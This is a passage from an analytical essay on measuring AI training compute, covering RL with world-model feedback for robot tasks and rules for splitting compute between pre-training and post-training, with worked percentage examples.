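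| Task | After supervised fine-tuning | After RL with world-model feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 22.0% | 68.0% |
| Duck | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push-T | 23.3% | 48.9% |
| Cup | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Average | 43.4% | 75.1% |

These are large gains, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the world model from the benefit of more training. A fairer test would give another copy of the robot's model the same compute for RL in the real world or for more supervised training. Four tasks are also too few to show how widely the method works.

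Imagined practice can use a lot of compute, because a diffusion world model may need many passes to generate each frame. Suppose a developer trained a world model once on a million hours of video, and it needs 25 passes per frame. Then 120,000 hours of imagined practice at the same frame rate would take as much compute as that training. With four passes per frame, the figure would be 750,000 hours. (Neither figure includes the compute for the agent itself.)

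As the agent improves, it reaches situations that were missing from the original video, where the world model's predictions are most likely to fail. The World-VLA-Loop system therefore trains the world model further on the improved agent's attempts. The world model is still learning to predict, but this training happens during RL, and the developer wouldn't need it without RL.

So far, the examples come from robots and games. Labs that sell coding agents have less use for world models, since their agents can practise on real software. Demand for them could grow if labs want general models to handle physical tasks, where real practice is slow and accidents are expensive.

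### The same 100 units under different rules

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute. Prediction training takes 60 and RL updates take 15. The other 25 go to generating rollouts, which the developer uses for RL and later adds to a pre-training corpus. Post-training's share is 40% if the analyst counts generating the rollouts as post-training, and 15% if the analyst counts it as pre-training.

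| Counting rule | Pre-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Generation belongs to RL | 60% | 40% |
| Generation belongs to making the pre-training corpus | 85% | 15% |
| Leave generation out | 80% | 20% |

Shen and colleagues count rollout generation as part of RL, which would give 40%. That rule is better when the developer generated the rollouts for RL and only later decided to reuse them, because reuse doesn't change what the compute was for. If the developer generated them to build a corpus, as in *No Second Run*, it makes more sense to count that compute as pre-training.

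Reuse across models can also lead to double counting. If the analyst counts the 25 units in the first model's RL and again in the second model's pre-training, the combined total will be 25 units too high.

Anyone forecasting the pre-training share therefore needs to state first how they will count compute. They need to specify the unit and whether the forecast covers one model's final run or all of a lab's training. They also need to assign mid-training, rollout generation, RL on ordinary text, and the compute used by judges, teachers and world models to a stage. For example, a workable rule would count FLOP in a named model's final run, put mid-training under pre-training, and put every rewarded rollout under RL, whatever text it came from. Other rules might be just as sensible, but forecasts made under different rules would not be comparable.

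The rule matters especially for video, because video could increase RL compute as well as pre-training compute. Suppose a lab uses 50 units of compute on pre-training and 50 on RL, then adds 10 units to train a world model on video. If it stops there, pre-training's share rises to 55%. If it also uses 30 units for RL inside the world model, pre-training's share falls to 43%.
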